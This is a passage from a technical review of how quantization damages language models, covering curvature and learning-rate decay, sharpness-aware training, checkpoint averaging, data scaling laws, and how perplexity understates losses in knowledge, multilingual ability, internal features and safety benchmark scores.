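Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian throughout training. Both rose abruptly when the learning rate decayed, as did the quantization damage. While the learning rate was constant, the largest eigenvalue rose for a time, but the rest of the top 25 eigenvalues stayed low and the trace was stable. The trace determines the expected damage from random error, and its curve closely resembled the quantization damage curve. Models trained at higher peak learning rates ended with a smaller trace and a smaller largest eigenvalue.

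One proposed cause is a limit on how steep a valley training can settle in. Suppose a weight is at distance w from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ. The slope there is λw, and a step with learning rate η moves the weight to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If the learning rate η times the curvature λ is more than 2, a step moves the weight to the other side of the valley, further from the bottom than it started. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200, and a rate of 0.001 allows up to 2,000. Lowering the rate lets the model settle in steeper valleys that it would have jumped out of at the higher rate.

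This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training* (2026) accounts for this rescaling and finds that, as predicted, the largest rescaled eigenvalue stays at its limit while the learning rate is constant and rises when the rate falls. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* also links learning-rate decay to higher curvature across open models, although a comparison of partial SmolLM3 runs with and without decay did not show the effect.

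The gradient is another possible cause. Its length also tends to grow near the end of training, and the second-order estimate usually leaves it out. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this with AdamC, an optimizer designed to prevent that growth. AdamC reduced the growth, but rounding raised the loss by almost the same amount as with the standard optimizer.

This evidence is still correlational, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis. They did not compute eᵀHe for the actual rounding errors, so we don't know how much of the extra loss the higher curvature would predict. The final learning rate also doesn't fully explain the damage from rounding. A cosine schedule with a much higher peak led to less damage than a warmup-stable-decay schedule, even though both rates became very small by the end.

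### Training for lower curvature

Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the training method to reduce curvature. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes a short trial step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training away from places where the loss rises steeply nearby.

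In models with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.08 nats when the models were trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), compared with 0.14 nats without it. On the longest runs, SAM cut the increase by a factor of two to three. Before quantization, the SAM models had similar or slightly higher losses than the others, so the benefit did not come from a lower initial loss.

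SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Watts and colleagues found that using it only while the learning rate decayed kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% more compute. They then tested this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, by training it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard optimizer.

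| Final training phase | Average score, 16-bit | Average score, 4-bit | Maths score, 16-bit | Maths score, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimizer | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

Watts and colleagues report that SAM reduced the loss in average score by 40%. They compared both 4-bit models with the standard model's average score of 43.2. Most of the advantage comes from GSM8K, the maths test in the last two columns. On the other nine tests, the models fell below their own 16-bit scores by an average of 2.3 points with the standard optimizer and 1.8 with SAM.

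SAM may also change other properties of the model that affect rounding. Watts and colleagues confirmed that it lowered curvature along the weight changes made by later fine-tuning, but they did not measure curvature along the rounding error. Even so, curvature probably plays some part, because SAM was designed to reduce it and reduced the damage from both rounding and noise.

### Averaging weights

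Averaging checkpoints can also make a model easier to quantize. The released OLMo2 models with 7 billion or more weights are averages of several versions, each trained on different data in the last phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the average lost less from 3-bit quantization than any of its components. The released SmolLM3, which combines two checkpoints weighted 90% and 10%, also lost less than either one.

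The valley picture suggests why averaging checkpoints can replace a lower learning rate. At a high rate, the weights keep jumping from one side of the valley to the other. If one checkpoint is 0.1 to the left of the floor and another is 0.1 to the right, their average is on the floor. The averaged model gets some of the benefit of settling without moving into a steeper valley.

To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and averaged the last five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. The averaged model had a higher loss than models whose learning rate had decayed before quantization, but a lower loss than all of them after 3-bit quantization. Their measurements also indicate that averaging leads to flatter regions of the loss landscape. In OLMo-1B, averaging released checkpoints improved the model both before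 and after 4-bit quantization.

### Is training data the real cause?

Another view is that models become more fragile simply because they train on more data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized them with GPTQ. For N weights, D training tokens and P bits, they fitted

loss increase ≈ C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

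where C is a constant. Doubling the data raises the damage by 42%, and doubling the number of weights lowers it by 21%. Past some point, further training improves the original model by less than it adds to the damage, so the quantized model gets worse. AWQ and round-to-nearest showed the same trend.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found nearly the same exponent for data, 0.53, in checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They suggest that weights hardly change late in training, so rounding pushes them outside the narrow range they have recently moved in.

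Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reply that neither analysis separates the effect of more data from that of a lower learning rate. The problem is clearest in the Pythia checkpoints, which come from partway through training. A later checkpoint has been trained on more data, but its learning rate is also lower. The weights change little late in training, which fits either explanation because a lower learning rate makes smaller changes.

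Kumar and colleagues avoided that problem by training a separate model for each amount of data, with a full cosine decay each time. But a cosine schedule that falls to zero keeps the learning rate below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of the run, so a run ten times as long takes ten times as many steps at low rates. Kumar and colleagues also found the same trend with a linear decay on their smallest model, but the number of low-rate steps increases with run length under a linear schedule too.

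When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the experiment, they again found that damage grew with data under a cosine schedule. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and not at all in a 160-million-weight one. Data alone therefore cannot explain the trend, though it may still have some effect, since damage still grew in the smaller model. The length of the final decay is unclear because the paper gives it as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, which would be 19,000 steps in the longest run.

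Later work has not fully separated the two causes. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished models. The noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens. Differences in the final learning rate can't explain this, because every run ended at the same rate. But the runs used cosine schedules, so longer training again meant more steps at low rates.

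Watts and colleagues also found that 4-bit rounding did more damage to models trained on more data. But for each amount of data, they chose the peak learning rate that gave the best model before rounding, which was 0.001 for 12 billion tokens and 0.0003 for 192 billion. When they raised the peak rate at 192 billion tokens, the damage fell, even at ten times the rate that was best before rounding. Developers usually lower the peak rate for longer runs, so they may see more damage with more data even if much of it comes from the learning rate.

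Both sides can accept the curvature explanation. Kumar and colleagues themselves speculate that longer training makes models more sensitive because curvature keeps rising. The two sides disagree mainly about what makes it rise.

Forecasts based on training data alone have also done poorly. Ouyang and colleagues predicted that 4-bit quantization would raise the loss of a 7-billion-weight model trained on 13 trillion tokens by 0.4 nats. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the GPTQ results given earlier for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, show increases of only 0.037 and 0.054 nats. The test texts and grids differ, but such a large gap suggests that constants fitted to Pythia don't apply to current models.

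### Does flatness fail to protect?

Armstrong (2026) reports a more extreme case in *When Flat Minima Fail*. He rounded the weights of all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M to the nearest value on a 4-bit grid, using groups of 128 weights. Rounding raised perplexity by 11% at step 70,000 and by 517% at the last step, 143,000. With 8-bit weights, the increase stayed below 1% throughout. Armstrong concludes that a flat minimum does not protect a model from rounding.

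The paper says that a model can have a largest Hessian eigenvalue near zero and still fail at 4 bits, but it doesn't measure curvature for any checkpoint. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature in models of the same size and design and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. Those were different training runs, so they don't establish what happened in Pythia-160M, but they don't support the claim that its loss landscape was flat.

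The second-order estimate predicts a very large contrast between 4 and 8 bits without the difference in kind that Armstrong also argues for. Over the same range, an 8-bit grid has steps about 17 times finer than a 4-bit grid, so its squared error is about 17² = 289 times smaller. At the last checkpoint, perplexity at 4 bits is 6.17 times the original, a loss increase of ln(6.17) = 1.82 nats. Dividing this by 289 gives a predicted increase at 8 bits of 0.0063 nats, or about 0.6% in perplexity, compared with the 0.79% Armstrong measured.

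The same calculation works roughly for earlier checkpoints:

| Step | Learning rate, share of peak | 4-bit perplexity increase | Predicted 8-bit increase | Measured 8-bit increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 100% | 5.9% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 77,000 | 50% | 12.7% | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 47.0% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 16% | 158.4% | 0.33% | 0.56% |
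| 143,000 | 10% | 517.1% | 0.63% | 0.79% |

This is rough arithmetic. Armstrong used one scale per row at 8 bits and one per 128 weights at 4 bits, so the 8-bit steps were less than 17 times finer in most groups. That would explain why every prediction is too low. A loss increase of 1.82 nats is far too large for the second-order estimate to be reliable, so the close match at the last step is partly luck. The damage from 8-bit rounding also grew about sevenfold after step 77,000, but from a level too small to matter in practice.

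Armstrong dates the start of the collapse to about step 77,000, when the original model's perplexity stopped improving. The learning rate was still at half its peak, so he argues that continued training after convergence caused the collapse, rather than the learning-rate decay itself. One run cannot separate these explanations, because the rate was falling throughout. Pythia-160M is also unusual. The original model's perplexity worsened from 33.4 to 35.3 after step 77,000, whereas the loss of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' models improved as the rate decayed. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Pythia models also start reusing their training data at around step 98,000.

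Armstrong then continued training from step 70,000 to step 100,000 with different learning rate schedules. Returning the rate to its peak every 10,000 steps led to a 16.7% increase in perplexity at 4 bits, compared with 12.3% for the normal cosine schedule. This may not contradict the evidence that higher rates help, because the comparison was made at the end of the third cycle, when the rate had just decayed again, while the normal schedule was still at 29% of its peak. These runs also used batches of about 8,000 tokens instead of 2 million, and the original model's perplexity worsened to 44 under both schedules.

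Armstrong suggests that late training may move weights away from the grid points. This can explain only part of the collapse. Even if every weight ended up halfway between two grid points, the average squared error would only triple, but the 4-bit loss increase grew 15-fold between step 77,000 and the end of training.

Coarser rounding steps are also an unlikely cause. Armstrong measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. It peaked at 27.9 around training step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 as the damage from rounding rose sharply. With fewer outliers, the grid should fit the typical weight better, so the relative rounding error probably shrank. Rising curvature could explain why a smaller error did much more damage, as could a shift in the error towards directions where the loss rises steeply.

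## How much task performance is lost behind a small loss increase?

The Hessian in the second-order estimate describes the curvature of an average loss. If tokens of kind k make up a share p_k of the text, then

H = p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

where H_k is the Hessian of the loss on tokens of that kind. A direction can therefore be steep for a rare kind of token and still look flat in the average, as with the few documents on which low-bit models do worst. If an error raises the loss by 2 nats, but only on the one token in a thousand that completes a little-known fact, the average rises by just 0.002 nats. But the probability of each correct answer falls by a factor of 7.4, for example from 60% to 8%, so the model will often answer something else.

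Task performance can also drop sharply when a small loss increase is spread evenly over all tokens. Suppose a maths solution needs 100 correct tokens in a row and the model cannot recover from a wrong one. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.995, it completes 61% of solutions. Lowering that probability to 0.990 adds 0.005 nats to the loss but reduces the success rate to 37%.

In the maths example, perplexity understates the damage but still ranks quantized models correctly, as would a good estimate of the average loss. With rare facts, even the ranking can be wrong, because two quantization errors with the same effect on the average loss can worsen predictions of different tokens.

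### Right order, wrong size

The most detailed comparison of perplexity and task accuracy covers activation quantization rather than weight quantization. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the input to every linear layer of four small models, usually to 4 bits and after a Hadamard rotation. They then asked each model 2,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open without supplying any text containing the answers.

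Within each model, they compared pairs of settings that differed in clipping, rotation or rounding rule. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on these questions. The same was true of 27 of 29 pairs on questions about a short passage and 21 of 23 pairs on questions about long documents.

The size of the damage was less obvious from perplexity. The table shows each model with the clipping range that gave the lowest perplexity, and the drops in accuracy are relative to the unquantized model's score.

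| Model | Rise in perplexity | Loss increase (nats) | Fall in TriviaQA accuracy | Fall in NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% | 0.068 | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 0.145 | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 0.093 | 13% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 0.060 | 14% | 11% |

Perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy fell by 10% to 23%. These percentages have no common scale, so the size of the gap depends partly on the units. For Llama-3.2-3B, the loss increase is only 3% when measured in cross-entropy instead of perplexity, which would make the gap look larger.

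After quantization, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58 new ones. To estimate how widely known a fact was, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three unquantized models could answer the question. Quantization removed 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model gave. Of those that all three others gave, it removed 19% in Qwen3-1.7B and 6% to 9% in the other models. The odds of losing an answer roughly halved with each additional model that gave it, and the model's own confidence in the answer added little to predicting whether it would be lost.

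When 4-bit GPTQ weights were added, the loss of Llama-3.2-3B rose by another 0.044 nats, while its drop in TriviaQA accuracy more than doubled, from 5.9 to 13.3 percentage points. In the other three models, accuracy fell by a further 0.9 to 3.5 points.

### Equal perplexity, different damage

To test whether only the size of the error matters, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in the rotated Llama-3.2-3B with Gaussian noise of the same total power. Perplexity was nearly the same, at 8.94 with noise and 8.84 with rounding, a difference of 0.011 nats in average loss. But of the 777 questions that the original model had answered correctly, the noisy model got 506 wrong, more than twice as many as the rounded model's 227.

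A second control kept the size of every error and randomized only its sign. With random signs, the model lost 242 answers, about as many as with real rounding. The signs therefore mattered little here, and the difference from Gaussian noise came from how the error's size was spread across the activations. The results were closer on Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 211 answers with rounding, 226 with random signs and 247 with Gaussian noise.

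Without rotation, the signs can matter a lot. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the hidden state at a single block and tested whether models could copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The table shows the median share of copying accuracy that four models kept.

| Change to the hidden state | Copying accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| 3-bit rounding | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 68% |
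| The same rounding errors with random signs | 70% |
| 3-bit rounding after a rotation | 98% |

With 3-bit rounding and no rotation, most values round to zero, and together these errors remove part of the signal. Giving the errors random signs breaks up this pattern without changing their sizes.

The diagonal version of the second-order estimate predicts the same loss increase in the first and third rows. Using the full Hessian could in principle give different predictions for the two rows, but 3-bit rounding raised median perplexity from 22 to 1,311, a change far too large for a quadratic estimate to be reliable.

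Sathyanarayanan and Xu also applied the deletions alone, leaving all other values exact. They quantized every layer input and asked the models to recall a value from a list of 16 pairs. At 6 bits without rotation, the deletions caused 54% as much damage as the full error in Llama-3.2-3B and 125% as much in Qwen3-1.7B. The other errors in Qwen3-1.7B must have partly offset the deletions. At 4 bits with a full rotation, the deletions caused 13% to 38% as much damage as the full error in four models.

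Rotation prevents most of these deletions. Without it, 93% to 98% of the inputs to one type of layer rounded to zero at 4 bits. After a full rotation, about a fifth did, and these accounted for 0.5% of the input's squared length. That share is similar for weights on a 4-bit grid, so deletion is probably a small part of the damage from ordinary 4-bit weight rounding.

Deletion may also explain one case where perplexity was a poor guide to task performance. An unrotated 6-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 14.98 and lost 23.0 points on TriviaQA, while a rotated 4-bit copy had a perplexity of 14.19 and lost 11.7 points. The other three models showed no such gap.

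### Protecting directions that matter for the loss

Sathyanarayanan and Xu ranked directions in the hidden state by the average squared gradient of the loss, kept the most sensitive ones at 8 bits, and rounded the rest to 2 bits. If task performance depended on the same directions as the average loss, this should preserve both.

At an average of 4 bits, this preserved only 11% of copying accuracy, compared with 68% for ordinary 4-bit rounding. Perplexity was also worse, at 90 compared with 55. The 2-bit rounding therefore harmed both copying and the loss more than the protection helped them, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether tasks and the loss depend on different directions.

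Protecting randomly chosen directions preserved 10% of copying accuracy, almost as much as protecting the same number of loss-sensitive directions. At an average of 5 bits, protecting random directions preserved 59% and protecting loss-sensitive ones preserved 64%. The average loss's sensitivity to a direction was therefore a weak guide to how much copying depended on that direction, though the ranking again ignored interactions between directions.

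### Weight rounding at 3 bits

Accuracy also falls unevenly across tasks when only the weights are quantized. Zhou and colleagues tested 76 quantized models from five families on 11 benchmarks. They measured retention, the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that remained. At 4 bits, most models retained over 90%. At 3 bits, retention depended heavily on the task, the quantization method and the model's size.

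| Model | 3-bit method | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Round-to-nearest | 60.2% | 33.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPTQ | 84.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | AWQ | 84.9% | 71.2% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | SpQR | 93.6% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GPTQ | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | GPTQ | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% |

GPTQ and AWQ preserved commonsense performance equally well in Llama-3-8B, but AWQ preserved 13 points more knowledge performance. SpQR leads partly because it uses more storage to keep outlier weights at high precision. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues measured a nominally 3-bit SpQR model at 4.12 bits per weight. At 2 bits, larger models no longer had an advantage, and none of the five Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ kept more than 8.4% of its above-chance accuracy.

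To explain the differences between tasks, Zhou and colleagues split each layer's signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, into three parts:

signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M is high when the weight error is small relative to the weights. S measures how strongly a task's activations line up with the original weights, and N measures how strongly they line up with the weight error. A given 3-bit model has the same M on every task, so the differences Zhou and colleagues found between Wikipedia text, commonsense questions and maths problems came from S and especially N.

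N depends on direction much as the alignment score does, but it uses activations from one task instead of general text. An XᵀX matrix built from that task could therefore reveal damage that an average over Wikipedia misses. The method comparison also fits the earlier account of GPTQ. Zhou and colleagues attribute GPTQ's remaining noise mainly to the size of its weight error, whereas round-to-nearest's error was both large and strongly aligned with the activations.

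Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that ranking weight quantizers by perplexity can give the wrong order for individual abilities. In Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights, AWQ raised perplexity from 19.9 to 21.0 and reduced accuracy at recalling paired values from 48.0% to 38.3%. SmoothQuant raised perplexity more, to 22.8, but reduced recall accuracy only to 47.3%. The test scored only 256 positions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

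### Layers that matter for mathematics

Which layers most need extra bits can also depend on the text. Wang and colleagues quantized one layer of LLaMA-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B at a time to 3 bits. They measured the rise in perplexity on general text and in cross-entropy on GSM8K school maths problems.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of layers and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The correlation was −0.08 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B. In LLaMA-3-8B, only two of the eight most important layers for perplexity were also among the eight most important for maths, which is the overlap expected by chance.

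Both rankings use cross-entropy, so they differ because of the text, not because one measures loss and the other accuracy. We would expect this if H₁ and H₂ have different steep directions. But the maths ranking also correlated only weakly with the ranking for science questions, at 0.20 and 0.08, so there may be no single set of layers for reasoning. If many layers are about equally sensitive, small measurement errors could also change their order in the rankings.

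Wang and colleagues then quantized all of LLaMA-3-8B to an average of 3.5 bits, varying how they assigned the bits and which text they used for calibration.

| Basis for assigning bits | Calibration text | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and maths | WikiText-2 | 8.59 | 33.7% |
| Perplexity and maths | Half WikiText-2, half maths | 8.72 | 46.2% |
| Perplexity only | WikiText-2 | 9.14 | 23.1% |
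| Random, mean of three runs | WikiText-2 | 8.97 | 30.6% |

Adding maths to the calibration text raised the loss on WikiText-2 by 0.015 nats but improved the maths score by 12.5 points. Calibrating on maths alone gave a slightly lower maths score of 44.6% and raised perplexity to 9.41. The narrower sample may have missed directions that other maths problems depend on.

Assigning bits by perplexity alone did no better than random assignment, even on perplexity, so the assignment rule was poor. Its low maths score is therefore not good evidence that protecting loss-sensitive layers harms reasoning.

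### The same weights in different languages

The damage from a single set of quantized weights can vary severalfold between languages. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) quantized Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using 128 English texts for calibration, and measured perplexity on web text in nine languages.

In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic, or loss increases of 0.30 and 1.47 nats. French was much closer to English, at 1.64. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with factors of 1.39 in English and 3.65 in Arabic. An average dominated by English would hide most of the increase in Arabic.

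English calibration is a plausible cause, because weight changes that barely affect the loss on English text may raise it sharply on Arabic text. Thomas did not compare GPTQ with round-to-nearest or with multilingual calibration, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the way GPTQ rounds weights. Quantization may also do more damage in languages that were less common in the models' training data.

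Thomas tried to repair the damage by adding a small correction to each layer, with a separate set of corrections for each language. He trained each set on 256 texts in that language to lower the next-token loss. Each set added only 0.12% more parameters. The table shows how much of the damage the corrections removed, averaged over the eight languages other than English. The accuracy test is GlobalMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

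| Model | Share of perplexity increase removed | Share of accuracy loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 17% |

Llama recovered more of its perplexity but less of its accuracy. When Thomas corrected only the lower half of Llama's blocks, perplexity recovered by about 10 points more on average across four languages, but the share of accuracy recovered fell to 9.5%.

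Thomas suggests that Llama's largest output errors occur in early layers, where they disturb many later layers, while Qwen's occur in late layers. Two models are too few to establish this. Training on web text may lower perplexity on similar text without repairing the quantization error. Giving the unquantized model the same training would help separate this effect from actual repair.

The LQER method corrects each matrix with the low-rank approximation that removes the most squared weight error. With the same number of added parameters, it removed only 5.5% of Qwen's perplexity increase, while Thomas's corrections removed 63.5%. In Russian, LQER made perplexity worse even though it brought the weights closer to the originals.

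### Internal features

Quantization may also change a model's internal computation without raising its perplexity. Researchers study this with sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a large set of features, each active on only a few tokens. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same autoencoder to a model before and after round-to-nearest weight quantization, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity after quantization correlated above 0.9 with its original activity on the same tokens.

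In Gemma-2-2B at 7 bits, perplexity fell by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the active features no longer met that threshold. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% and only 51.3% of the active features still met it. No feature fell below a correlation of 0.5 at either precision, so rounding distorted the features without eliminating them.

The apparent improvement in perplexity is weak evidence because the unquantized model's perplexity was abnormally high, and rounding can improve such poor predictions by chance. Duan measured 458.5 on WikiText-2 using chunks of 256 tokens, and 46.4 with longer overlapping windows. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model and dataset. They started every window with a special beginning-of-text token, which Duan's test lacked, and this difference could explain much of the gap.

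Results from the much smaller Pythia-70M are easier to interpret. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3% and 86.3% of features survived; at 6 bits, the figures were 14.7% and 62.4%. Perplexity and feature damage increased together, but the features had already changed noticeably at 7 bits, when perplexity was still close to the original. Duan did not test whether these changes affected what the model could do.

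### Safety behaviour

Average loss on ordinary text can also miss changes to what a model learned in safety training. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quantized the weights and activations of instruction-tuned models to 4 bits and measured their accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. This accuracy is an indirect measure of whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

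| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Perplexity | General tasks | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety and instruction training | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| After that training, unquantized | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Quantized with OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Quantized with Wee and colleagues' method | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

OSTQuant, which learns scalings and rotations before rounding, raised the loss by 0.14 nats. The average score on 11 general tasks fell by 2.7 points, while the safety score fell by 5.1. The safety score fell less in two other models, by 2.9 points in Qwen2-7B and 1.1 in LLaMA-2-7B.

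Wee and colleagues' method instead chooses a transformation that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the safety-trained model and pushes them away from those of the earlier model, particularly on tokens where the two disagree most. This recovered about half of the lost safety score, even though perplexity was slightly higher than with OSTQuant.

The first two rows suggest why perplexity is a poor guide here. Safety and instruction training raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.16 nats but improved the safety score by 12.3 points. A weight change that partly reversed this training could therefore lower perplexity while making the model less safe.
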